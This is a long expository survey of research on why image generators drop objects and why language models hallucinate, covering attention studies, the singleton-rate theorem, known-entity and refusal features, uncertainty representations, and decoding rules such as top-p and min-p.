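The image generator Stable Diffusion connects the prompt to the picture through cross-attention, in which each image patch supplies a query and each word supplies a key and a value. The weights for each patch add up to one across the words, but a word can receive little weight from every patch. With the prompt "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", all the patches might give most of their weight to "bowl", and the picture would then contain no cat.

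Colours can end up on the wrong object in a similar way. If the patches that form a bench attend to "yellow", which describes the bowl, the bench may turn yellow. Part of the error could arise earlier, because the text encoder mixes information between words before the image network receives them.

Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, tried to restore neglected objects during generation. For each object word *s*, their method finds the patch *p* that attends to it most. It then calculates a penalty from the most neglected word:

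$$\mathcal L=\max_s\left(1-\max_p A_{p,s}\right)$$

If the highest weight on "bowl" is 0.9 and the highest weight on "cat" is 0.2, the penalty is 0.8. The method changes the noisy image slightly to lower this penalty, then continues denoising. It does this only in the first half of generation, because later steps no longer move objects around. By the 20th of 50 steps, each object word should have a patch that gives it a weight of at least 0.8.

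In the published examples, animals and objects that had been missing appeared, often with the right colours. Chefer and colleagues attribute the better colours to the text encoder, which has already added information about "blue" to the representation of "cat". The experiment is good evidence that attention can be used to recover an object, but weaker evidence about why the object was missing, because the method alters the image itself and so affects everything else the network computes.

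Attention maps are also harder to interpret when an object is missing from the picture. In one of their examples, the model left out a requested frog, yet the map for "frog" still highlighted parts of the image. The method also has to ignore a marker at the start of the prompt that always receives a lot of attention. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, found a similar pattern in newer diffusion models such as FLUX.1, which concentrate attention near the boundary between text and image tokens and in the corners of the picture. A heavily weighted position may therefore have little to do with the objects the user requested.

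FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 process words and image patches together in one sequence, so the unfinished picture can also affect how the model represents the words. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Baek, Lew and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the key vector for a word such as "car" indicates that the car is missing from the picture. Partway through generation, a simple classifier trained on key vectors from one attention head in FLUX.1-Dev was right 91% of the time. Classifiers for another 299 heads were right more than 80% of the time.

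This signal might only reflect what is in the picture so far, so the researchers changed it to test whether it also affects what the model draws. They took the average difference between keys for missing and present objects, then shifted the word's keys further in the "missing" direction early in generation. This made the models more likely to draw the object. On a benchmark scored from 0 to 1, FLUX.1-Dev's score rose from 0.81 to 0.92 for prompts with two objects and from 0.18 to 0.40 for prompts with six. Stable Diffusion 3.5 improved from 0.82 to 0.89 and from 0.24 to 0.35, respectively.

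FLUX.1-Dev's score for matching colours to objects rose only from 0.79 to 0.80, while its score for shapes rose from 0.50 to 0.58. Strengthening a word's influence doesn't ensure that it affects the right region.

These results show that widely used open image models still drop objects, especially when a prompt names many of them. Baek and colleagues tested models released in 2024, so their results don't give error rates for the leading closed systems of late 2026. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes leakage between separate objects in newer models that produce video with sound, where information can also leak between the picture and the soundtrack.

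### Why no single attention measure identifies errors

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Role-Break in Attention Heads* that low attention to the image is not a consistent warning sign of errors in vision-language models, which suggests that it doesn't cause most of them. They measured how each head in two models divided its attention among the image, the user's text, the system's instructions and the model's own earlier words. They then compared correct and hallucinated tokens when the models wrote captions and answered yes-or-no questions.

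None of the six measures tested was linked to errors in the same direction across heads, layers, models and tasks. For image attention, the direction reversed between the two tasks. A rule such as "less attention to the image means a likely error" would therefore work in some settings and fail in others.

Attention still contained a lot of information about errors. Each head distributed its attention in a characteristic way when the model was correct, and this pattern changed in consistent ways for hallucinated tokens. A simple classifier that kept each head's measurements separate scored a hallucinated token higher than a correct one about 93% of the time, averaged over six models and four benchmarks. Averaging the heads within each layer discarded much of this information. Attention to the image was unusually high for some errors and unusually low for others.

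Wang and colleagues say they can't tell whether these departures cause errors, result from them or reflect an attempt at correction. They improved accuracy by reversing yes-or-no answers that the classifier flagged, which tests whether the classifier recognises errors. Reversing an answer doesn't change the attention that preceded it, so the improvement doesn't show what caused the errors.

Attention is also a weak predictor of hallucination when the facts in a prompt come from a database. In Li, Han and colleagues (2026), *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, a Llama 2 model answered 5,000 questions about films from lists of short facts. When the model hallucinated, it attended slightly more to the facts that directly linked question and answer, and less to the surrounding facts, but this measure's correlation with correctness was only −0.05. The similarity between the model's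 internal activity and the supplied facts correlated with correctness at 0.15.

The effect of attention also depended on this similarity. When similarity was low, the model hallucinated in 22.2% of answers with broad attention and 10.9% of those with concentrated attention. Li, Han and colleagues interpret low similarity as a failure of the feed-forward layers, but they measured similarity in the residual stream near the end of the network, which also contains the output of attention.

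### A web agent that invents page elements

The method from *ReDeEP*, which strengthens attention heads and weakens feed-forward layers, performed poorly in a more realistic setting. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it operated live websites. At each step, the model had to choose from a list of available actions, but 32.6% of the 2,071 actions it chose weren't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't among its options.

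The researchers first disturbed individual components while the model was choosing valid actions, multiplying the output of each feed-forward layer by ten and adding noise to each attention head. Some of these changes produced invalid actions, but these were often strings of nonsense, whereas the model's natural errors were plausible labels such as "Search make, model, or keyword". The tests therefore showed that the model needed certain components, but did not reproduce the original fault.

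They then tried to correct the natural errors. The best combination of changes tripled the output of all the heads in layer 22 and halved that of three feed-forward layers. It fixed 8.9% of the invented actions but turned 2.4% of the valid ones into errors. At those rates, it would fix about 60 errors in the whole dataset and cause about 34 new ones. Also strengthening the heads in layer 27 fixed fewer errors and turned 27.6% of the valid actions into errors.

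Patching confirmed that the list of actions influenced the choice, but didn't identify a responsible component. After the researchers corrupted the list, restoring the entire residual stream at one late layer recovered up to 0.36 of the lost probability of the word "Search", a typical start to an invented action. Restoring one attention layer's output recovered at most 0.075, and restoring one feed-forward layer's output recovered at most 0.067.

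The relevant part of the prompt also changed from step to step. In about half of the valid actions, the model reused an element from an earlier step. Corrupting the list made little difference in these cases, because the model could take the name from its own history. Attributing an error to attention on the wrong place requires knowing the right place, and sometimes both the list and the history were right.

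Steering worked much better than adjusting components. Aghzal and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that separated valid from invented actions, and moving the activity along it fixed 85% of the errors while spoiling 7% of valid actions. Steering lost much of its effect when they changed the list from JSON format to a numbered list, so the direction had evidently captured something about the format as well as the error.

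### What the interventions establish

Removing a head eliminates both what it reads and what it writes. The experiments on vision-language models therefore show that certain heads carry a false premise into the answer, but not that those heads attended to anything unusual. The heads may have been working normally, since copying a number from the user's prompt is usually correct and is an error only when the number is wrong.

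Other interventions more directly change where a head attends. Randomising the scores of copying heads made truthful answers less likely, and shifting the keys of object words restored missing objects. In the flip-flop task, training models to attend more sharply reduced their errors. For ordinary language-model errors, the claim that attention was misplaced or too diffuse is still based mostly on attention maps and correlations. *ReDeEP* reports the only direct count, in which attention had usually reached the right passage.

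None of these experiments tested whether unusual attention can cause an output that is both new and valuable. They counted false answers, missing objects and mismatched colours. A bench that takes its colour from a nearby bowl might make a better picture, but it would count as an error in these tests. The nearest evidence comes from methods that force image models to attend to neglected words. *Attend-and-Excite*, for example, helps a model draw the unusual prompt "a lion with a crown", but the idea came from the user, and the change in attention only helped the model carry it out.

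## Unlearned facts and the internal checks that should stop a guess

Accurate attention can't help when neither the prompt nor the training text contained the fact needed to answer a question. The model can then decline to answer or guess. In this section, hallucination means a plausible but false statement, usually a wrong guess.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

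### Why true training text still leads to false statements

Kalai and his co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, prove that learning to imitate text leads to some false statements even if everything in the text is true. Their proof links producing valid statements to recognising them.

Divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. The model gives each statement *x* a probability $\hat p(x)$, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to *E*. Now imagine a quiz in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If the share of wrong quiz answers is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid"), then

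$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here *δ* measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold with the total the training distribution gives them.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to fail the quiz. If the model accepts an error as valid, it must give that error a probability above $1/|E|$. The error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the quiz, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears there. If the model rejects valid statements, the training distribution puts some probability on statements that the model places below the threshold, and a calibrated model must put about the same total on them. Valid statements can account for only a little of that total, since each gets at most $1/|E|$, so the rest goes to errors.

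If a model never encountered a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, each date gets 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, and is rejected. The correct date makes up half the quiz, so rejecting it gives a misclassification rate of one half, and *δ* is zero because no date is above the threshold. The bound is 1 − 1/364 and the true error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

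### Counting the facts that appear once

To turn this into an error rate for birthdays in general, we need to know how often a question concerns someone missing from the training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, *N*.

The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If question *c* has a probability $\mu_c$ of turning up in any one example, and always comes with an answer, then

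$$\mathbb E[\text{singleton rate}]=\sum_c \mu_c(1-\mu_c)^{N-1},\qquad \mathbb E[\text{unseen share}]=\sum_c \mu_c(1-\mu_c)^{N}$$

The two sums are nearly equal when each question is rare, so singletons can be used to estimate the size of the gap. The singletons aren't necessarily the facts the model gets wrong, since it may have memorised them.

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, Kalai and colleagues expect a model with only basic training to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem has correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

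$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where sr is the singleton rate and $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question *c*. For birthdays there are 364 wrong answers, so the second term is only 0.005. The third term matters much more. With 100 million training examples it is 0.015, and a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 18.0% wrong. With a million examples it is 0.118, which lowers the guaranteed minimum to 7.7%. With 10,000 examples the bound falls below zero and so rules nothing out. The "at least 20%" is thus an approximation for very large datasets.

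Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated algorithm can keep its error rate to roughly the singleton rate or less, so the bound can't be raised much in this setting.

### What the theorem assumes

The singleton theorem applies to facts with no pattern, where each answer is random and independent of the others. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these last three assumptions fail. Capitals of countries, by contrast, appear so often in the training text that their singleton rate is zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

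*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), which calls singletons "monofacts", notes that the theory treats paraphrases as the same statement. A birthday that appears in two differently worded obituaries is therefore not a singleton, so measuring the singleton rate in real text requires matching paraphrases.

Calibration is the assumption that later training can most easily break. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated because its output looks nothing like the training text. Adding some honest refusals to that text doesn't stop the model from guessing. If the text contains answers to 90% of birthday questions and refusals for the rest, a model that imitates it will also answer about 90% of the time, including when it never learned the date.

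Basic training tends to make *δ* small. If the model put too much or too little total probability above the threshold, multiplying all those probabilities by a constant would improve its predictions, so a model at a minimum of the training loss has no such imbalance. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after basic training and less so after reinforcement learning. The theorem therefore doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished assistant. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also argues that hallucination isn't inevitable, because a model can abstain.

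*Innovation* (2026) re-examines the theorem that Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, which the newer theorem extends. One version of the 2024 theorem no longer guarantees hallucination once the training corpus is large enough, which leaves open the possibility that more data would eliminate it. Another version removes that limit by assuming more about how probability is spread over facts. *Innovation* also distinguishes proving that a model must sometimes hallucinate from proving how often it will. The singleton rate concerns how often a model hallucinates, and proving that requires the stronger assumptions.

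Some of the most familiar fabrications don't fit the singleton theorem. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, points out that published works usually appear in many places, such as CVs, web pages and other papers' reference lists. Their singleton rate should be low, yet models often invent references. The paper suggests that the network stores such facts poorly, less reliably than a database filled from the same text. The general inequality allows for this, since a poor classifier also has a high misclassification rate, but it doesn't explain what goes wrong inside the model.

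### Why grading rewards a guess

Later training could teach a model to decline when it lacks an answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

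"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and stating this penalty in the instructions, where *t* is the confidence above which answering is worthwhile. A correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 70% sure would then expect 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points from answering, so it should decline.

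The *Nature* version tests how grading affects the measured benefit of one simple remedy. The model answers a question twice, compares the answers and declines to answer if they disagree. The researchers applied this to 4,326 factual questions without telling the models how they would be scored. The table gives the average score under two grading rules.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score if errors cost one point | Same score with check |
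|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered accuracy in every model but raised every score that penalised errors. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject it. The check also raised scores at every penalty when the instructions stated the scoring rule. Without the check, all four models scored below zero even when told the penalty was three or nine points, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

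This is good evidence that accuracy is the wrong measure for choosing a reliable model, but weaker evidence that accuracy tests caused the guessing, because the researchers didn't train the same model under different grading rules. OpenAI's summary also states that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations.

Rewarding guesses can make sense when they are easy to check. In OpenAI's October mathematics project, a failed attempt did little harm if a computer could check the proof, but someone who asks for a birthday usually has no such check.

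### A refusal that is on by default

The statistical argument treats the model as a list of probabilities. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the Dallas and rhyming prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also examined what happens inside that model when it has an answer and when it doesn't.

Researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that lead the model to refuse. The question-and-answer format between user and assistant activates these features by default. Features for familiar people and things suppress them, which removes the refusal.

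When someone asks the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, two pathways run in parallel. One combines features for Jordan and for sport to favour "basketball". In the other, the Jordan features activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and so allow the model to give the answer.

The researchers also asked the model about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up. "Unknown name" features supported the refusal, nothing suppressed it, and the model said it couldn't identify his sport. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features or suppressed the "can't answer" features, the model claimed fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess. Removing the refusal was enough to produce a hallucination.

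Because the pathways are separate, a name can be familiar enough to stop the refusal even when the model hasn't learned the requested fact. Suppose the default gives the first word of a refusal a logit of 6, and the best guess has a logit of 2. The refusal is then about 55 times as likely as the guess. If a familiar name lowers the refusal's logit by 5, the guess becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the refusal, although the model knows no more about the answer.

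Lindsey and colleagues found an error of this kind that they hadn't induced. They asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, or to say that it didn't know. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. The model declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. The attribution graph showed "known answer" features active for Karpathy. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by him too.

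The false authorship suggests that at least some invented references have a cause the singleton rate doesn't explain. Karpathy's name is familiar because it appears throughout writing about AI, and a celebrated paper from his field is a plausible guess. But this evidence comes from one prompt in one small model. The intervention shows that the "known answer" features were necessary for this error, but it doesn't show that they cause most invented references.

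### Recognition features in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, then sorted the names by whether the model could correctly recall facts about each one. They used sparse autoencoders to look for features active on the last token of a name.

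Some features responded to known names across all four categories, and others to unknown names across all four. The features that generalised best were in the middle layers. This suggests that the model has a general signal for whether it recognises a name, separate from what it has learned about any particular player or city.

Steering showed that the signal affects behaviour. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the chat version of Gemma, the model refused nearly all questions, even about famous people. Strengthening the "known" feature made it refuse less often and make up facts about unfamiliar people, such as an obscure player's birth date. The researchers compared these effects with those of randomly chosen features, which helps rule out that any strong disturbance would do the same.

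The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before chat training, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training probably linked refusal to a distinction the base model already made. This would explain how a model can learn to decline questions about names that weren't in its refusal examples.

The features also affected the attention heads that normally carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend less to unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature on a familiar name reduced their attention to that name, and strengthening the "known" feature on an unfamiliar name increased it. In Gemma, recognition therefore influences both retrieval and refusal. A false signal of familiarity could make the heads read from a name that carries no useful facts.

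This is also a reason to doubt that the two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku are completely independent. The studies used different models and methods, so neither exactly replicates the other. But both found that artificial familiarity produces fabrication and artificial unfamiliarity produces refusal, which is stronger evidence than either study would provide alone.

### Uncertainty that barely affects the output

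In the account above, the check fails because a familiar name produces the wrong signal. In *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) propose that the signal is usually right but barely affects the output. They compared models' internal activity on 500 factual questions that the models mostly answer correctly with their activity on 2,000 impossible questions, some with false assumptions, and on questions that the models answered correctly only 20–30% of the time.

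At each layer, the "boundary" direction runs from the average activity for factual questions to the average for uncertain ones, so movement along it should track uncertainty. In the last layer of a Qwen 2.5 model, the average position along this direction was −22.5 for factual questions, +93.9 for error-prone questions and +125.0 for impossible questions. The model answered many of the error-prone questions confidently, even though their average position was much closer to that of the impossible questions than to that of the factual ones.

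The researchers also estimated the local intrinsic dimension of this internal activity, the same measure of variability that helped identify malformed hands. They report in their summary that it was two to three times as high for uncertain inputs, but their main results for language models show smaller increases. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose from 11.8 for factual questions to 15.1 for error-prone ones and 18.1 for impossible ones. Across the three models in that comparison, the increases ranged from about 1.3 to 1.6 times. The researchers did find a larger ratio in an image generator, PixArt-Σ, where paradoxical prompts had 2.5 times the dimension of ordinary ones at one layer.

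These differences show that the model represents the two kinds of question differently, but they don't show that it detects its own ignorance. The sets of questions came from different sources, so their wording and variety may explain some of the separation.

The claim that the signal barely reaches the output depends on separate measurements. Ruscio and Thompson moved the activity slightly along the boundary and recorded how much the output probabilities changed. The change was small in late layers, but moving the activity in a random direction had about the same effect. In Llama, the sensitivity was 5.85 along the boundary and 5.98 in a random direction. The weak effect on the output therefore isn't specific to uncertainty.

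In Llama's late layers, however, a larger push along the boundary changed the most likely token in 66% of cases, compared with 43% for a random push. In Qwen's late layers, the figures were 16% and 15%. The direction affects the output in some places but doesn't reliably lead to an expression of doubt. The changes to activity that would make words such as "unsure" more likely were almost perpendicular to the boundary at every depth, so moving towards "uncertain" did little to favour those words.

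The researchers tested whether the missing connection mattered by adding one. A classifier used the model's internal activity to estimate whether a question was uncertain, and the program raised the logit of a word such as "unsure" in proportion to that estimate. Refusals rose from 0% to 100% in Llama 3.2 3B and to 99.75% in Qwen 2.5 3B. But with a large enough multiplier, any classifier that scores these questions highly would make the model produce that word. The test also used only uncertain questions, so it doesn't show how many answerable ones the model would have refused.

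Both were base models, which haven't been trained to decline, so a refusal rate of 0% is unsurprising. When Ruscio and Thompson pushed answerable questions strongly towards "uncertain", Llama's output turned into repetition 55% of the time. A similar push produced refusals in the chat version of Gemma. Refusal training may build the connection that Ruscio and Thompson found missing. They propose the opposite, that such training makes the output less sensitive to uncertainty. But they compared the base version of one model with the chat versions of others, so the difference could also come from the model family. Measuring one model before and after refusal training would be a better test.

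### Information that steering can't recover

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, studied a similar gap in a medical task. They gave 400 patient messages to Qwen 2.5 7B, and 144 of these described a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model's replies flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45%. But when a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity was given one hazardous and one harmless message, it scored the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time.

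Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. The two numbers aren't really comparable, because one measures ranking and the other measures how many hazards the model reported. The 45% is also partly an artefact of the software that searched the replies for warning phrases, and an improved version of the software raised it to 73%.

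The dataset also made the classifier's task easier. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. A classifier that only distinguished the physician's messages from the patients' would score about 83%. The actual classifier scored 98.2%, so it probably detected something about the hazards, but the model's internal knowledge may be less complete than that score suggests.

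To correct the errors, Basu and colleagues calculated the difference between the model's average activity for detected hazards and for missed ones, then added it at one layer while the model wrote its reply. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards and spoiled 4 of the 65 correct detections. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 and spoiled 5, no better than adding a random direction. Patching at a different layer corrected at most 16 and spoiled 5.

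Steering with sparse autoencoder features had no effect, although 3,695 features were statistically associated with hazards. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The autoencoder may also have been poor, since they trained it on only these 400 messages and its features were not very sparse, with about 1,455 active per token. A fourth method, applied to a model built around named medical concepts, corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but undid 25 of 47 correct detections. Changing random concepts had similar effects.

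A classifier can thus detect information that the model doesn't use, or that it uses in a way that adding one direction can't control. Steering worked much better on the web agent in the previous section, so it doesn't always fail. Basu and colleagues suggest using the classifier separately, to send doubtful cases to a person. This only requires that the classifier can detect the information.

A model's wording is a much poorer sign that its answer is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but so few wrong answers were hedged that hedging hardly separated right from wrong. Given one wrong and one right answer, choosing the more hedged one would identify the wrong answer only 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. Some questions left out who or what they referred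 to. Models attempted 471 answers to these questions, and only 27 mentioned the missing context or the assumption the model had made.

A model could also respond to uncertainty by being less specific. For example, when asked about an obscure person's birthplace, it could name a country instead of inventing a town. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) tested whether models do this, using made-up subjects. It reports that models have the information they would need, an internal representation of how specific their next words will be, but don't use it to avoid false details.

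### How the explanations fit together

The statistical and circuit accounts are compatible because the first mostly explains the gaps that training leaves in a model's knowledge, and the second mostly explains how the model decides whether to answer. Familiarity with a name is an imperfect guide to that decision, because a name can appear often in the training text without the particular fact needed for a correct answer. The worst case would be a famous person's unpublicised birthday, since the familiar name would suppress the refusal even though the model had never learned the date.

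Together, but not separately, the two accounts imply that when answers are missing from the training text, models should invent them more often for famous names than for obscure ones. Researchers could test this on a model with public training data by matching questions for difficulty and varying only how often the names appear in that data. If strengthening the "unknown" feature then removed the extra errors, that would link the training statistics to the circuit.

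Researchers disagree about what training rewards. If the same words lead to "heads" in half the training examples and "tails" in the other half, a model gets the lowest average loss by giving each a probability of one half. Kalai and colleagues' theorem relies on this calibration. Ruscio and Thompson argue that predicting the next token always pushes a model towards certainty, because the loss on each example keeps falling as the probability of the correct token approaches one. This is true of a single example, but not of the average when the same words have different continuations. Spreading probability evenly over 365 birthdays therefore represents ignorance accurately, but the software still has to draw one date, and the reader sees only that date.

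Missing knowledge can't explain errors in which the model already gives the right answer substantial probability. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* tested Qwen and Llama models with between 0.8 and 72 billion parameters. At the point where a model committed to an answer, the paper added up the probabilities of the different tokens that could begin the same answer. In 16–47% of the chat models' hallucinations, the correct answer had substantial probability, and this share rose with model size. As models learn more facts, a larger share of their remaining errors may come from choosing badly among answers they can already produce. *HACK* (2025) identifies a group of hallucinations in which the model has the right knowledge but still gives a wrong answer with high certainty. Some remedies that worked well on average did much worse on these cases.

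Refusal is the wrong remedy for such errors, because the model could have answered correctly. It would also do little for common associations that displace rarer facts, or for mistakes learned from false training text. Miscounting letters is another kind of error. When asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, although D appears only once. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to models processing text as tokens such as "D" and "EEP" instead of single letters. The related model DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly by first spelling out the word in its reasoning. The question involved no missing fact or unfamiliar name, so neither the singleton rate nor the recognition features would have predicted the mistake.

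## Sampling unlikely words, and what follows from one

If a model gives the correct token a probability of 80%, a random draw misses it one time in five. According to the sampling explanation, such draws cause many of a model's errors and some of its originality. Hallucination again means a plausible but false statement.

### What temperature does to the odds

A token's probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *z* is its logit and *T* is the temperature. Suppose only four tokens are possible, with logits of 3, 1, 0 and −1. The table gives their probabilities in percent at three temperatures.

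| Logit | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.9 | 83.1 | 57.9 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 21.3 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 12.9 |
| −1 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 7.8 |

Temperature never changes the tokens' ranking by probability. Raising it from 1 to 2 makes the last token about five times as likely, and most of that added probability comes from the first token. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the top token.

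Small risks add up over a long text. If each draw has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad draw in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. At 0.1% per token it is still 18%. In real text the risk is uneven, because most tokens are nearly certain and a few carry most of it. A bad draw may also produce only a clumsy word.

The number of tokens matters too, since a real vocabulary has tens of thousands. Suppose one token has a probability of 90% and 100,000 others share the remaining 10% equally. Sampling at a temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to sum to 1, which leaves the top token with less than 1%. Real models don't spread the remaining probability this evenly, but the example shows how a moderate increase in temperature can turn sensible text into nonsense.

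### Cutting off the tail

Most software therefore removes unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-p sampling sorts the tokens from most to least probable, keeps them in that order until their probabilities add up to at least *p*, and discards the rest. It then rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens and draws one. With *p* set to 0.9, it keeps two of the four tokens above when the temperature is 1, and three when the temperature is 2.

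*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed a different rule called min-p. It multiplies the top token's probability by a fixed fraction, such as 0.1, and keeps every token at or above that cutoff. In the example, the cutoff is 8.3% at a temperature of 1, where two tokens remain, and 5.8% at a temperature of 2, where all four remain.

Min-p's cutoff is strict when the model is confident and loose when it isn't. In one example, the model had to supply the next word in a sentence about rainbows and refraction, and "light" had a probability of 98.3%. Raising the temperature to 3 reduced that to 34.4%. Top-p then still allowed "water" and "moisture", while min-p kept only "light" and "sunlight".

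These rules assume that a model's tail is less reliable than its head. This is probably true, because the formula can't give any token a probability of exactly zero, and the model has seen few examples of each rare continuation, so it has little evidence for ranking them.

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested tokens in the tail. They gave a Qwen model a story to write, forced it to use each candidate token in turn, and let it finish the text greedily each time. A second model judged whether each result was acceptable. Acceptable tokens appeared far down the ranking, mixed with unacceptable ones, so loosening a cutoff to keep more usable words also admits nonsense.

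They also tried a filter that kept only the tokens judged acceptable, applying it to the first two tokens of each text. Its outputs scored 0.40 for diversity, compared with 0.33 for a rule that keeps a fixed number of tokens, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p. Each rule used its best settings that kept at least 80% of outputs acceptable. The scores varied a lot, so the order of the ordinary rules is uncertain. Still, the model evidently had usable alternatives that a cutoff by rank couldn't isolate.

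### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. The table shows the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on school mathematics problems worked step by step.

| Rule | *T* = 0.7 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 1.5 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cutoff | 29.6 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Top-p | 36.1 | 27.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
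| Min-p | 35.2 | 30.9 | 18.4 | 6.2 |

On a harder science test, min-p kept 24.6% accuracy at a temperature of 3, while the other rules tested there fell below 6%. But each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Min-p preserved the model's ability to name an option, but its accuracy was no better than guessing.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, disputed the claims. Nguyen and colleagues had asked people to rate texts for quality and diversity, but left out the scores for sampling with no cutoff, which were a third of the total. When these scores were included, min-p was significantly better in five of 12 comparisons, and in only one after a correction for multiple tests. In written comments, more participants preferred sampling without a cutoff than preferred min-p.

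Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch also repeated the mathematics test on nine models, with 31 temperatures and six settings for each cutoff rule. When every rule received the same amount of tuning, min-p did about as well as the others. With a different prompt format, it scored higher for two of 12 models.

The two sets of results are compatible. Min-p clearly limits the loss of accuracy at a temperature of 1.5, but top-p at 0.7 has the highest accuracy in the table above. The human ratings don't support accepting lower accuracy in exchange for more variety either. In a second study by Nguyen and colleagues, with settings that allowed more diversity, min-p scored lower on both quality and diversity at a temperature of 2 than at 1.

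### After an unlikely token

If the model draws "Salzburg" after "Schubert was born in", the most natural continuation is about Salzburg. One unlucky draw can lead to a fluent paragraph of false detail, even if every later draw is the most likely one.

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, tested how firmly a model commits to a wrong start. Akarlar sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, at a temperature of 0.7. A program classified the completions by searching for expected phrases. For 27 prompts, the model gave at least two correct and two false completions. When it had to name the capital of Myanmar, for example, it wrote Naypyidaw three times and Yangon, the former capital, 17 times.

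Since the prompt was identical each time, only the random draws could separate the correct answers from the false ones. In 23 of the 25 prompts analysed, the model's predictions diverged after the first drawn token. This is partly expected, because the predictions can't differ until the drawn tokens do, and many of the prompts require the answer right away.

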